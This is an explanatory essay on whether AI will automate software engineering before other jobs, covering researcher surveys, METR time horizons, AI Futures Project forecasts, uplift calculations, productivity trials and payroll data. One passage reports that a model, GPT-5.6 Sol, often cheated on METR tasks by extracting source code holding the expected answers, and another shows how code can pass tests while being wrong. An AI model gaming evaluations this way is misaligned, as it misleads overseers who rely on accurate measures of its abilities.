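# Will AI automate software engineering well before other occupations?

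## Who expects coding to be automated first, and why?

Coding is writing and changing computer programs. Software engineering is the whole job around it: deciding what to build, reviewing colleagues' changes, deploying the result and taking responsibility for it when it breaks. Large language models, AI systems that learn from huge amounts of text and code, now do a growing share of the coding. Many forecasters, and company leaders such as Anthropic's Dario Amodei, expect AI to take over coding before accounting, law or truck driving. Amodei said in March 2025 that AI might write essentially all code within a year.

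The expectation that coding will be automated first combines three claims, and any one of them could be true without the others. The first is that AI is better at coding than at other skilled work. The second is that the number, pay or duties of software engineers will change before those of other workers. The third is that automating coding might speed up AI progress itself, because AI R&D, the research and engineering that produces better AI systems, consists partly of coding. The strongest version of this third claim is that it would lead to a software intelligence explosion, in which AI keeps improving AI software at an accelerating rate without any growth in computing hardware. A compute bottleneck could prevent that, if the computing power available for experiments limits the speed of research however much labour there is. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett expect more from broad automation,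 the use of AI throughout the economy, than from automating AI R&D, partly because they think an AI able to do a researcher's whole job could do most other jobs too.

Automating tasks is also different from automating an occupation. If an engineer spends 16 hours of a 40-hour week writing code and AI reduces that to zero, the occupation still exists because 24 hours of other work remain. The engineer gets through a week's work 1.67 times as fast, which is a large gain. Forecasters call this factor "uplift".

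### How the ranking turned over

Software looked like one of the safer fields in 2013, when Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University published *The Future of Employment*. They estimated the probability that computers could take over each of 702 US occupations, perhaps within a decade or two. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they labelled 70 occupations by hand as automatable or not. They then trained a statistical classifier to predict these labels from how much each occupation requires skills such as dexterity, originality and persuasion, and used it to score the full list. Heavy-truck drivers scored 79%, computer programmers 48%, developers of systems software 13% and developers of applications 4.2%. In US labour statistics, "programmer" means someone who mostly turns other people's designs into code, so even this ranking put coding at much higher risk than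 the rest of software engineering.

*GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), which assessed the potential effect of language models, reversed the order. Occupations that rely on programming and writing scored high on exposure, and manual work scored low. An occupation's exposure is the share of its tasks for which a language model, or software built on one, would at least halve the time needed without loss of quality, whether or not anybody uses AI for them. People and GPT-4 judged this task by task. The two studies do not strictly contradict each other, since Frey and Osborne estimated the chance that a whole occupation would be automated, while exposure counts tasks that could be done faster, so a programmer whose tasks are all exposed could still keep their job.

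Machine-learning researchers have given mixed answers on whether coding will be automated first. The research group AI Impacts has surveyed them repeatedly since 2016, when 352 responded. According to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), those respondents expected AI to drive trucks by 2027, to work as a surgeon by 2053, and to automate all occupations in 122 years. For the 2023 survey, AI Impacts found e-mail addresses for 20,066 authors at leading conferences and journals, and 2,778 researchers took part.

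*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports when AI researchers expected 39 tasks to become feasible for AI. "Feasible" meant that one of the best-resourced labs could build a system to do the task in under a year if it chose to. The researchers gave at least even odds by 2028 to each of two coding tasks, building a payment-processing website from scratch and fine-tuning a downloaded language model (training it further for a purpose) without help. They expected replicating a high-quality machine-learning paper to become feasible in 12 years, and researching and writing one in 19.

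The survey covered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, but not software engineers. The closest evidence comes from a write-in question in which respondents named an occupation likely to be among the last to be automated. "Computer and Mathematical" jobs drew 91 answers, more than any other category, compared with 77 for the sciences and 56 for healthcare practitioners. That category includes mathematicians and computer scientists as well as programmers, and the respondents had just answered a question about AI researchers, so some were probably naming their own job. Still, the same population that expected AI to be able to build a payment site within five years also placed computing occupations among the last to be automated.

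The forecasts depended heavily on how the questions were worded. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when machines would do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and the aggregate forecast reached 50% in 2047. When they asked others the same about every *occupation*, the date was 2116. Respondents asked to name a year for a given probability put the all-tasks milestone 17 years away, while those asked to name a probability for a given year put it 34 years away. Because these effects are so large, the survey is weak evidence for fine-grained predictions such as the order in which occupations will be automated.

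Grace wrote in July 2025 that results from the survey's 2024 wave "should be out soon", in a reply to AlexChalk's *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (2025). The Forecasting Research Institute has more recent forecasts from a panel of experts and superforecasters, people with a strong record of prediction. In its survey at the end of 2025, *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the median expert expected the best model to solve 14% of the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, during 2026. The survey also found that models had already exceeded most panellists' near-term benchmark forecasts. By May 2026 the panel had raised its expectations of AI's impact, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

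### Why code suits the way companies train AI

Much of the argument that coding will be automated first is based on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task and gets a score, and training then makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Scoring an essay or a legal strategy takes a person, or a second model that imitates a person's judgement. A machine can often score code by running it against tests, which are small checks of what the program should return. A score computed this way is called a verifiable reward.

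Suppose an online shop wants to charge $5 for delivery, and nothing on orders of $50 or more. The model has to write a function that takes the order total and returns the charge. There are three tests: a total of 20 must return 5, a total of 50 must return 0, and a total of 80 must return 0. One attempt looks like this:

```
def delivery(total):
    if total > 50:
        return 0
    return 5
```

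An order of exactly $50 is charged $5 here, so the second test fails and the attempt scores 0. Another attempt uses `>=` instead of `>`, so it passes all three tests and scores 1. Training repeats this over a great many tasks, with many attempts at each, and nobody needs to read the code.

The tests miss many errors. A function that returns 5 when the total is exactly 20, and 0 for everything else, also scores 1, though it would give a $30 order free shipping. More tests would catch that error, but not a solution that repeats the number 50 in six files, all of which somebody will have to find and change when the shop raises the limit to $60. If the shop meant $50 after discounts, a customer with a $55 basket and a $10 voucher should pay for shipping, but no test written from the original instruction would reveal this. Keeping code maintainable and finding out what to build are a large part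 of what separates software engineering from coding, and this reward measures neither.

A model can also attempt coding tasks in a container, an isolated software environment that starts in seconds. A company can run thousands of containers at once and reset them if the model deletes everything. Electricians' work has no equally convenient test environment, and the researchers in the 2023 survey estimated that AI was 17 years away from being able to wire a new home. Programmers have also published an enormous amount of their work, while law firms and consultancies mostly keep their drafts private. Published code often comes with bug reports, corrections and tests, so one repaired bug can supply a ready-made exercise with the broken program, a description of the fault and a way to check the repair.

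The customers for coding tools are another reason to expect coding to be automated first. The people who build coding models write code all day and notice failures at once, and other developers are quick to try new tools. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, reached annualised revenue of over $2.5 billion nine months after its release, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). That revenue was one reason the forecasting group moved its forecast dates earlier.

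Some evidence suggests that verifiability matters as much as this explanation requires. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by the research institute Epoch AI, reports a clear acceleration in three of four measures of AI capability. The acceleration coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and which improved two to three times as fast as other models. The three measures rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a machine can check answers. The fourth, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It also has models write code, but it allows only five submissions and no outside tools, a set-up that companies had not been training for. So the acceleration seems to depend more on what models are trained to do than on whether the task involves code. However, WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which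 makes a change in trend hard to detect. Epoch AI also had no comparable data from other fields, so the result is consistent with faster progress in coding than elsewhere but does not measure the difference.

Daniel Paleka argues in *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* (2025) that every serious AI competitor is trying to automate one job, AI R&D, because gains there compound, and that other work can wait until those gains run out. He expects automation to reach researchers fairly steadily, while teachers or novelists notice little for a while and then a lot at once. He makes an exception for work that brings in money or investment, which is a big exception because companies can sell AI for office work as well as for code. But if he is broadly right, coding's lead is partly due to companies' priorities, and they could narrow it by changing those priorities.

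### From superhuman coder to Automated Coder

The best-known forecasts focus on coding because of what its automation might lead to, and do not rank it against other occupations. In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, an August 2026 episode of the podcast AXRP, Lifland explained that he and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project forecast coding automation first because they want to know when AI research will be automated next, after which capabilities might improve very quickly. The group, which includes former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027* in April 2025, a scenario in which coding automation leads to superintelligence in about a year.

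The scenario depends on a milestone called the superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company does, much faster and more cheaply. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) specifies that the company could use 5% of its computing budget to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has research engineers, with each agent finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. Coding here does not include choosing which experiments to run.

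One of their two methods started from an AI that does very well on a benchmark of AI R&D tasks and added up the time needed to close each gap between it and a superhuman coder. One was the gap in the delivery example, between work that comes with tests and work that comes with only a vague description. Lifland estimated that closing it would take 6 months at the 2024 rate of progress, Nikola Jurkovic estimated 3, and the forecasting company FutureSearch estimated 18. The other method extrapolated time horizons, which the evaluation organisation METR measures. An AI's time horizon is usually the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that it completes half the time. Lifland and Jurkovic required success 80% of the time instead, and started from a time horizon of 15 minutes.

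In December 2025, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* replaced the superhuman coder with the Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This milestone is somewhat weaker because it drops the 30-fold speed requirement. It is also odd to forecast, since no company is likely ever to face that choice. Research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them, is part of a later milestone, the superhuman AI researcher. That milestone is reached when a company would rather rely only on automated researchers than on the best human team working without AI.

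The table gives each forecaster's median, the date by which he or the group sees even odds.

| Forecaster | April 2025 (superhuman coder) | January 2026 (Automated Coder) | April 2026 (Automated Coder unless marked) | August 2026 (Automated Coder) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | – | late 2029 | mid-2028 | November 2027 |
| Eli Lifland | 2030 | early 2032 | mid-2030 | January 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | – | – | – | January 2029 |
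| Nikola Jurkovic | 2028 | – | – | – |
| FutureSearch | 2033 | – | 2031 (superhuman coder) | – |

In April 2025, Kokotajlo gave no separate date for the superhuman coder, but his median for artificial general intelligence was 2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026). FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) describes FutureSearch's own revision as a move from 2032, but that was its model's output, and its overall forecast had been 2033. FutureSearch had expected research bottlenecks, commercial distractions and government intervention to slow development. A year later, it still thought these obstacles were real but doubted that they would slow development as much as it had expected.

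News about AI explains only part of these swings. The dates moved later in 2025 mainly because the group rebuilt its model and came to expect less help from AI in the years before full coding automation. They moved earlier in April 2026 because METR's time horizons were growing faster than the group had assumed. Kokotajlo also cut the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder needs, at 80% reliability, from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him, which shows how much these forecasts depend on personal judgement.

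A cruder check is to compare actual progress with the pace of the AI 2027 scenario. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) first estimated that quantitative progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later put it at about 75%. At 75%, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gives wide ranges around its August medians. Kokotajlo's 80% interval runs from January 2027 to April 2030, and Lifland's from June 2027 to October 2070. All the August dates assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Lifland's August forecast is almost the same as his April 2025 one, but it is for an easier milestone. By November, the group expected even the superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027 (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*).

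### Extrapolating from uplift

The August update relies less on time horizons, because nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite one would do. Its authors' preferred starting point is coding uplift at AI companies. An uplift of 1x means no help at all, so they assume that the excess over 1 is what grows exponentially. If uplift is now $U_0$, the milestone needs $U^*$, and the excess doubles every $d$ months, the wait is

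$$t = d \times \log_2\frac{U^* - 1}{U_0 - 1}.$$

The code behind the April 2025 forecast did not subtract the 1, so it calculated the speed-up halfway between 1.1x and 8.5x as 3.06x instead of 1.87x. This error shifted the model's median by about nine months.

Kokotajlo's inputs are an uplift of 2x today, a doubling time of 5 months and a requirement of 20x. The excess must grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19) ≈ 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. Counting from mid-August 2026, that gives May 2028. His overall median is half a year earlier, partly because the group's full model has the doubling time shrink as automation advances. Here is how the simple version responds when one input changes and the others stay put:

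| Uplift now | Doubling time | Uplift needed | Wait | Arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 5 months | 20x | 21 months | May 2028 |
| 1.04x | 5 months | 20x | 44 months | spring 2030 |
| 1.2x | 5 months | 20x | 33 months | May 2029 |
| 4x | 5 months | 20x | 13 months | September 2027 |
| 2x | 3.5 months | 20x | 15 months | November 2027 |
| 2x | 8 months | 20x | 34 months | June 2029 |
| 2x | 5 months | 32x | 25 months | September 2028 |

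The last row shows why the authors like the method. The full model puts the required uplift at 32x, and using that figure changes the forecast by less than four months. Present uplift is a much bigger problem because the available estimates vary so widely. A METR study found between 1.04x and 1.2x, which METR considers too low because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff gave an average estimate of 4x in a spring 2026 survey. Kokotajlo's 2x is a compromise between the METR result and self-reports, which he thinks are probably too high.

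The doubling time is even less certain. The speedup reported in Anthropic's surveys rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. The excess over 1x therefore grew twelvefold, doubling about every two months. But the earlier figure came from a group chosen for heavy use of Claude Code, and the later one followed an unusually large jump in model quality. Correcting for the jump gives a doubling time of about 3.5 months, which Kokotajlo raised to 5 because colleagues had the impression that the trend was slower.

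A commenter on the AI Futures Project post raised the more basic objection that speeding up human programmers does not show that AI can work without them. AI could make programmers 20 times faster and still be unable to finish any project alone, if every project has an essential piece that a person must supply. The full model assumes that no task stays with humans for good, because the share of coding tasks that AI can do follows an S-shaped curve whose ceiling is above 100%. The AI Futures Project defends this assumption by arguing that a permanent human remainder is unrealistic. That is plausible in the long run, but a forecast for 2028 also depends on the last few tasks being automated on schedule, and those may well be the ones for which nobody can write a test.

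## How much of a software engineer's work does AI do now?

AI writes most of the code at some companies, but nobody has a good measurement of its share of the whole engineering job. The nearest figure is Anthropic's estimate that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI R&D work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Claude "led" a task if it completed most of it from a broad prompt while a person supervised. The estimate weights tasks by how long they would take a person, and relies partly on Claude's own ratings. The rest of the evidence comes from benchmarks, companies' counts of AI-written code, randomised trials and surveys, which differ widely on the size of the effect.

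### How METR measures a time horizon

METR starts by timing people. It pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do self-contained tasks that a machine can score. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, or an estimate where METR has no reliable human times. An AI agent then tries each task six times, and METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the task's length. The curve is logistic, and one way to write it is

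$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^k},$$

where $t$ is the task's length for a person, $h$ is the time horizon and $k$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When $t = h$ the chance is exactly 50%. Take a horizon of 27 hours and, for simplicity, $k = 1$. The agent then has a 90% chance on a three-hour task, 80% on one of 6.75 hours and 20% on one of 108 hours.

The 27 hours in a 27-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and agents usually finish much faster. An agent's chance of success also varies among tasks of the same length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR timed were new to each task, so a "two-hour task"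 is one that takes a new hire two hours. Someone who has worked on the same program for years might need far less time.

METR's older tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and by spring 2026 the best models were close to that limit. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported results on a new set of longer, more open-ended tasks. Public models had horizons of up to 27 hours, and horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

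The models did worse on tasks that could not be scored automatically. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff did not consider any of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR's rating of the models on evaluation design has nevertheless risen in a year from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" for the newest ones, such as Claude Opus 5.5. Opus 5.5 does much better when it has something to test its work against. Given up to 12 hours to improve working scientific programs, it beat the experts' own solutions on 86 of 100 tasks, according to EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Outperformed Expert Solutions* (2026).

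### What follows if the trend continues

A working month is about 167 hours. Going from 27 hours to 167 takes log₂(167/27) ≈ 2.6 doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, that would take about 9.5 months, until early September 2027. At the older pace of one doubling every six to seven months, it would take until spring 2028. METR's first extrapolation, in early 2025, put this milestone in 2030.

In late November, ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the time horizons were much less certain. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28–47%, and a systematic timing error as large as the usual difference between one person and another would shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way. If the true horizon today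 is anywhere from 12 to 62 hours, a month-long horizon is between 5 and 14 months away, so even this wide range moves the date by only nine months. If METR gave harder tasks to better engineers, however, it has underestimated how long the hard tasks take, which could affect the doubling time. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check.

The meaning of a month-long horizon is less clear. According to a January 2026 METR note, every task in the suite is self-contained, while most months-long work involves other people. An AI with a one-month horizon might be able to do a month of an engineer's work alone, or only with a manager's usual feedback, and no task in the suite tests which. Even if an AI needs half as many interventions as before, each one may take longer because the AI fails in more complicated ways.

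### How far to trust the hours

METR (2026) had particular trouble measuring OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June because the model often cheated, for example by extracting source code that contained the expected answer. Its time horizon was 11.3 hours if the cheating attempts counted as failures, 71 hours if they were excluded, and over 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR did not consider any of the three a robust measurement.

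Long tasks are also scarce, so a few results can move the curve a lot. *How to game the METR plot*, a critique of the benchmark, notes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on almost 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours but got an estimated horizon of only 59 minutes, because it failed every task lasting two to four hours. A year later, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March she thought this much too conservative. METR's November figure of 27 hours is close to her January prediction, though it comes from different tasks.

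The difficulty of a task for AI also rises unevenly with the time it takes a human. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted a more flexible curve to the results of 26 AIs on 228 tasks, and found that tasks that take humans 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute ones was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This makes some of the earlier progress look less impressive, but the best model had already passed this easier range by March 2025, so the unevenness does not explain the growth since then.

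The most serious criticism is that agents do worse on ordinary work than the simple curve above predicts. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives data on tasks that the company's researchers delegate to agents. In October, agents working without human intervention finished 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The curve, with a 27-hour horizon, would predict about 90% on a three-hour task. Agents did best at monitoring training runs for problems (79%) and much worse at some coding, such as writing the code that serves models to users (25%).

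In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used these data and similar data from Google to argue that forecasts based on METR's chart are far off. He calculates that, at 80% success, METR-style estimates of the same models' horizons are 33 times as long as their horizon on OpenAI's internal work and 41 times as long as on Google's. Part of this gap probably has little to do with ability. Researchers hand over harder tasks as agents improve, some of the tasks may be impossible, and an agent that needs one question answered doesn't count as finishing unaided. Naam's ratios also depend on converting a general capability score into hours. But these problems are unlikely to explain all of a gap this large, and METR itself has found something similar. When it asked open-source maintainers to review AI-written patches that had passed a benchmark's tests, they would have rejected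 about half.

METR's January note reports that AI's time horizons are about as long in mathematics as in software, but 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by looking at the screen, partly because the models process images poorly. This supports the claim that AI is more capable at coding than at much other work, with mathematics as an exception.

### Shares of AI-written code

In March 2025, Dario Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, and would later write essentially all of it. In October 2025 he said that the 90% figure was already true at Anthropic and at some companies it worked with, and in January 2026 an Anthropic spokesperson put the company-wide share at 70–90%. The prediction was roughly right for his own company, but almost certainly too early for programmers in general, given what much larger companies were reporting.

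| Company | Date | Share | What the company counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | June 2024 | 50% | Characters accepted from AI autocomplete, out of those plus the ones typed by hand |
| Google | October 2024 | over 25% | New code that AI generated and engineers accepted |
| Google | April 2025 | over 30% | Code checked in with accepted AI suggestions |
| Google | early 2026 | about 50% | Code that agents wrote and engineers reviewed |
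| Microsoft | April 2025 | 20–30% | Code in the company's repositories, for some projects |
| Anthropic | January 2026 | 70–90% | Code across the company, by an unpublished method |

The apparent halving of Google's share in the summer of 2024 comes from a difference in what was measured. Its researchers counted characters in an editor, leaving out pasted text, while its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, was describing new code across the company. Microsoft's figure was a rough estimate that Satya Nadella gave during an on-stage conversation. Every company in the table sells AI coding tools and produced its own figure.

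In *Who Is Using AI to Code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026) made an independent estimate by training a classifier to recognise AI-written Python functions and running it on millions of contributions to GitHub, the main site for sharing code. By the end of 2024, AI was writing about 30% of the Python functions from US contributors. Yet programmers who moved to that level of AI use made only a few percent more code contributions.

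AI's share of code can also rise without engineers doing less work. A team might write 1,000 lines a week by hand, then start using an agent that adds 9,000 lines a week of tests and internal tools the team would not otherwise have written. AI would then write 90% of the code, but the team would still write its 1,000 lines and would also have 9,000 more to review and maintain.

Amodei has since made a bolder prediction about the job itself. In January 2026 he said that AI might be six to twelve months from doing most, maybe all, of what software engineers do from start to finish, a window that ends in January 2027. Claude's 26% share of Anthropic's AI R&D in August, with people supervising, is well short of "most", but it was under 1% six months earlier and could have risen a lot by now.

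### What happens when researchers run trials

Trials avoid the counting problem by comparing people who have AI with people who do not. In the best-known early trial, *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023), 95 freelance programmers were asked to write a simple web server in JavaScript. Those with GitHub Copilot, then mainly an autocomplete tool, took 71 minutes on average and the others took 161, so the Copilot group was about 2.3 times as fast. But AI is unusually well suited to writing a small new program with a clear specification. *The Effects of Generative AI on High Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2024) studied ordinary work, combining trials that covered 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company. Access to Copilot raised the number of completed code changes by 26%, with a wide margin of error, and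 newer staff gained more.

METR's 2025 trial found that experienced developers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they were allowed to use AI. Becker, Rush and colleagues recruited 16 developers who had worked for an average of five years on large open-source projects. The developers listed 246 real tasks from those projects, and the researchers randomly chose which ones they could use AI for, mostly the Cursor editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. They knew their code extremely well, so there was less for AI to add, and they spent time reading AI-generated code that they mostly rejected.

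METR repeated the trial with newer tools and published the results in February 2026. Developers from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited ones took 4% less, though both confidence intervals included zero. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that the newer models do speed developers up. The trial understated the gain partly because some developers who expected AI to help did not take part, and some who did take part held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. For example, AI might halve the time for five of a developer's ten tasks and make no difference to the other five. If the developer submits only the second five, the trial finds no effect. Many developers had also started running several agents at once, which made it unclear how much time any one task took.

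METR's newest study design avoids the refusals by giving every participant AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to speed up a script for fine-tuning a model and were randomly assigned either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result, which is 1.8 times as fast. This figure measures progress between two models rather than uplift over working without AI. The task was also ideal for AI because a script's speed is easy to measure.

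### What developers report

Many more developers use AI than trust it. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey of about 49,000 people, 84% used AI tools or planned to, but 46% distrusted the accuracy of the output and 33% trusted it. The most common complaint, from 66%, was that answers were almost right. Around 70% of those who used agents said agents saved them time on specific tasks. 64% said AI was not a threat to their job, down from 68% a year earlier.

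A 2025 survey of nearly 5,000 technology professionals by DORA, a Google research programme on software delivery, found even wider use, with 90% using AI at work. More than 80% thought it had made them more productive, and 30% had little or no trust in the code it generated. Given the results of METR's first trial, the 80% figure is weak evidence that AI actually sped up their work. Both surveys also predate the agents of 2026.

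More recent reports come from smaller groups. *Technostress in the Age of AI* (de Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues, 2026) collected written answers from 121 software professionals in 26 countries up to August 2026. Respondents described the strain of constantly learning new tools, remaining accountable for technical work that AI had changed, and preparing for an uncertain career. The questions were specifically about difficulties, so the answers cannot show how common these feelings are. In a survey of 101 people at OpenAI, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep frontier agents. If output is proportional to team size, that implies the agents multiply a team's output by at least 1.67, but the choice was hypothetical.

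### Why the measures disagree

Much of the disagreement about how much of an engineer's work AI does disappears when the hours are written out. Suppose a hypothetical engineer used to spend 12 hours of a 40-hour week writing code and 28 on everything else. AI now writes 90% of the lines, which cuts the writing to 2 hours but adds 5 hours of checking. The same work now takes 35 hours, which makes the engineer 1.14 times as productive.

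A company would report that AI writes 90% of this engineer's code, while a well-run trial would find the 1.14x speedup. The engineer might well remember the ten hours of typing saved, forget the five hours of checking added, and report a 1.33x speedup. METR could give the same AI a day-long task with a clear specification and automatic tests and find that it succeeds more than half the time, because the benchmark leaves out the checking and most of the 28 hours. These measures differ even more when the engineer runs several agents in parallel, because each task may take longer from start to finish while more tasks get done in a week.

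If AI wrote the last 10% of the lines, this engineer would save at most 2 hours, and the uplift would rise to 1.21x. If AI instead took over a quarter of the other 28 hours, the uplift would be 1.43x. But the work in those hours is the hardest to write tests for, and the models METR tested did worst on that kind of work.

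## Are software jobs changing before other jobs?

Software jobs are among the first that AI has changed, but customer service jobs began changing at about the same time. In US payroll data, both fields have fewer young workers and more older ones than in 2022. Coding is more clearly ahead of other work in what AI can do and how much people use it, although both are hard to compare across occupations.

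### How large coding's lead is

The broadest comparison is METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), which estimates time horizons from nine existing benchmarks. Horizons for coding, competition mathematics and science questions were all roughly one to three hours and doubled every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen were much shorter but growing about as fast. The horizon for Tesla's self-driving software, which METR measured differently, took about 20 months to double.

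In March 2025 the gap between coding and screen-based work was about 50-fold, or log₂(50) ≈ 5.6 doublings. At four months per doubling, screen-based work was a little under two years behind. That delay will stay the same if both keep doubling at that pace, but coding's lead over driving was growing.

These estimates date from early 2025 and leave out most of the economy. Management and nursing are the two most common highly paid occupations in the US, and the benchmarks test almost none of the skills they need. Benchmark designers also favour tasks that are easy to run and score, which are the easiest to train a model on. Coding is therefore probably further ahead of work in general than it is of the other tasks in these benchmarks. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

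Software's lead looks much smaller on GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark of realistic tasks from many occupations. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 had matched industry experts on it, according to Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026). But AI's economic effects were still muted, which Epoch AI attributes to benchmarks needing clean, self-contained tasks, while most jobs are messier.

The same Epoch AI researcher also gave AI agents three real tasks. The first was to rebuild an interactive website for an economic model, which would take a person several days. The agent produced a site that ran but made wrong predictions. The second was to write an article, but the draft had so many small errors that the researcher preferred to start again. The third was to move a finished article from Google Docs to two websites, which takes a person about two hours. One agent could not manage the copying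 and pasting, and another invented the footnotes.

The researcher gave even odds that AI would succeed at the coding task by late 2027, at publishing by mid-2028 and at writing around the end of 2028. These are one person's guesses about three tasks, but they put coding only about six months to a year ahead, even though the coding task was much longer than the publishing one. Writing is expected to come later partly because there is less money in automating it. The US has about 1.7 million software engineering jobs with median pay of $133,000, and about 350,000 writing jobs at around $70,000. Multiplying jobs by median pay gives roughly $226 billion a year for software and $25 billion for writing, so a company that can automate either has about nine times as much to gain from software.

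### Who uses AI, and for what

In February 2026, computing and mathematical tasks made up about 35% of conversations on Claude.ai and nearly half of the traffic from other companies' software that calls Claude. *Agentic AI in the Software Development Lifecycle* (Bhati, 2026), a review of research on coding agents, reports these figures from the Anthropic Economic Index. Computing and mathematical occupations employ 3.4% of US workers, so their tasks' share of Claude.ai conversations is about ten times their share of US jobs.

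That ratio exaggerates software's lead. Anthropic is known for its coding tools, so programmers are more likely than other office workers to choose Claude, and the index doesn't cover use of other companies' assistants. A biologist who asks for help with a script also adds to the computing total, because the index sorts conversations by task rather than by the user's occupation.

AI use is spreading in other jobs too. By January 2025, people had used Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks in 36% of the occupations Anthropic tracked, and a year later the figure was 49%. Software developers rank lower on Anthropic's measure of "effective" coverage than on a simple count of tasks. Bhati attributes the lower rank to the difficulty of the tasks developers delegate.

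### Young developers and their older colleagues

The best-known evidence on employment comes from the payroll records of ADP, a company that handles pay for about one in six US workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) uses these records to track employment by age in occupations grouped by their exposure to AI.

*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) reports that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 11% between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and June 2026. In the other three-fifths, it grew by about 10%. Employment in the exposed group is therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81), up from a 15% shortfall a year earlier. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Most of the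 adjustment came from employers hiring fewer young people, not from more of them leaving.

Developers follow this pattern closely. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard*, which updates the results monthly, shows large declines among developers aged 22 to 25, modest declines in the next age groups and growth among older developers. Crypto.news' *Software Developer Jobs Have Dropped 20% Since 2022* (2026), citing Stanford's 2026 AI Index, reports that the youngest group had shrunk by nearly 20% since late 2022.

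However, customer service representatives show almost the same pattern as developers. The gap between more and less exposed young workers also remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out technology firms and computing occupations. If AI had so far affected only software jobs, removing them would have closed the gap.

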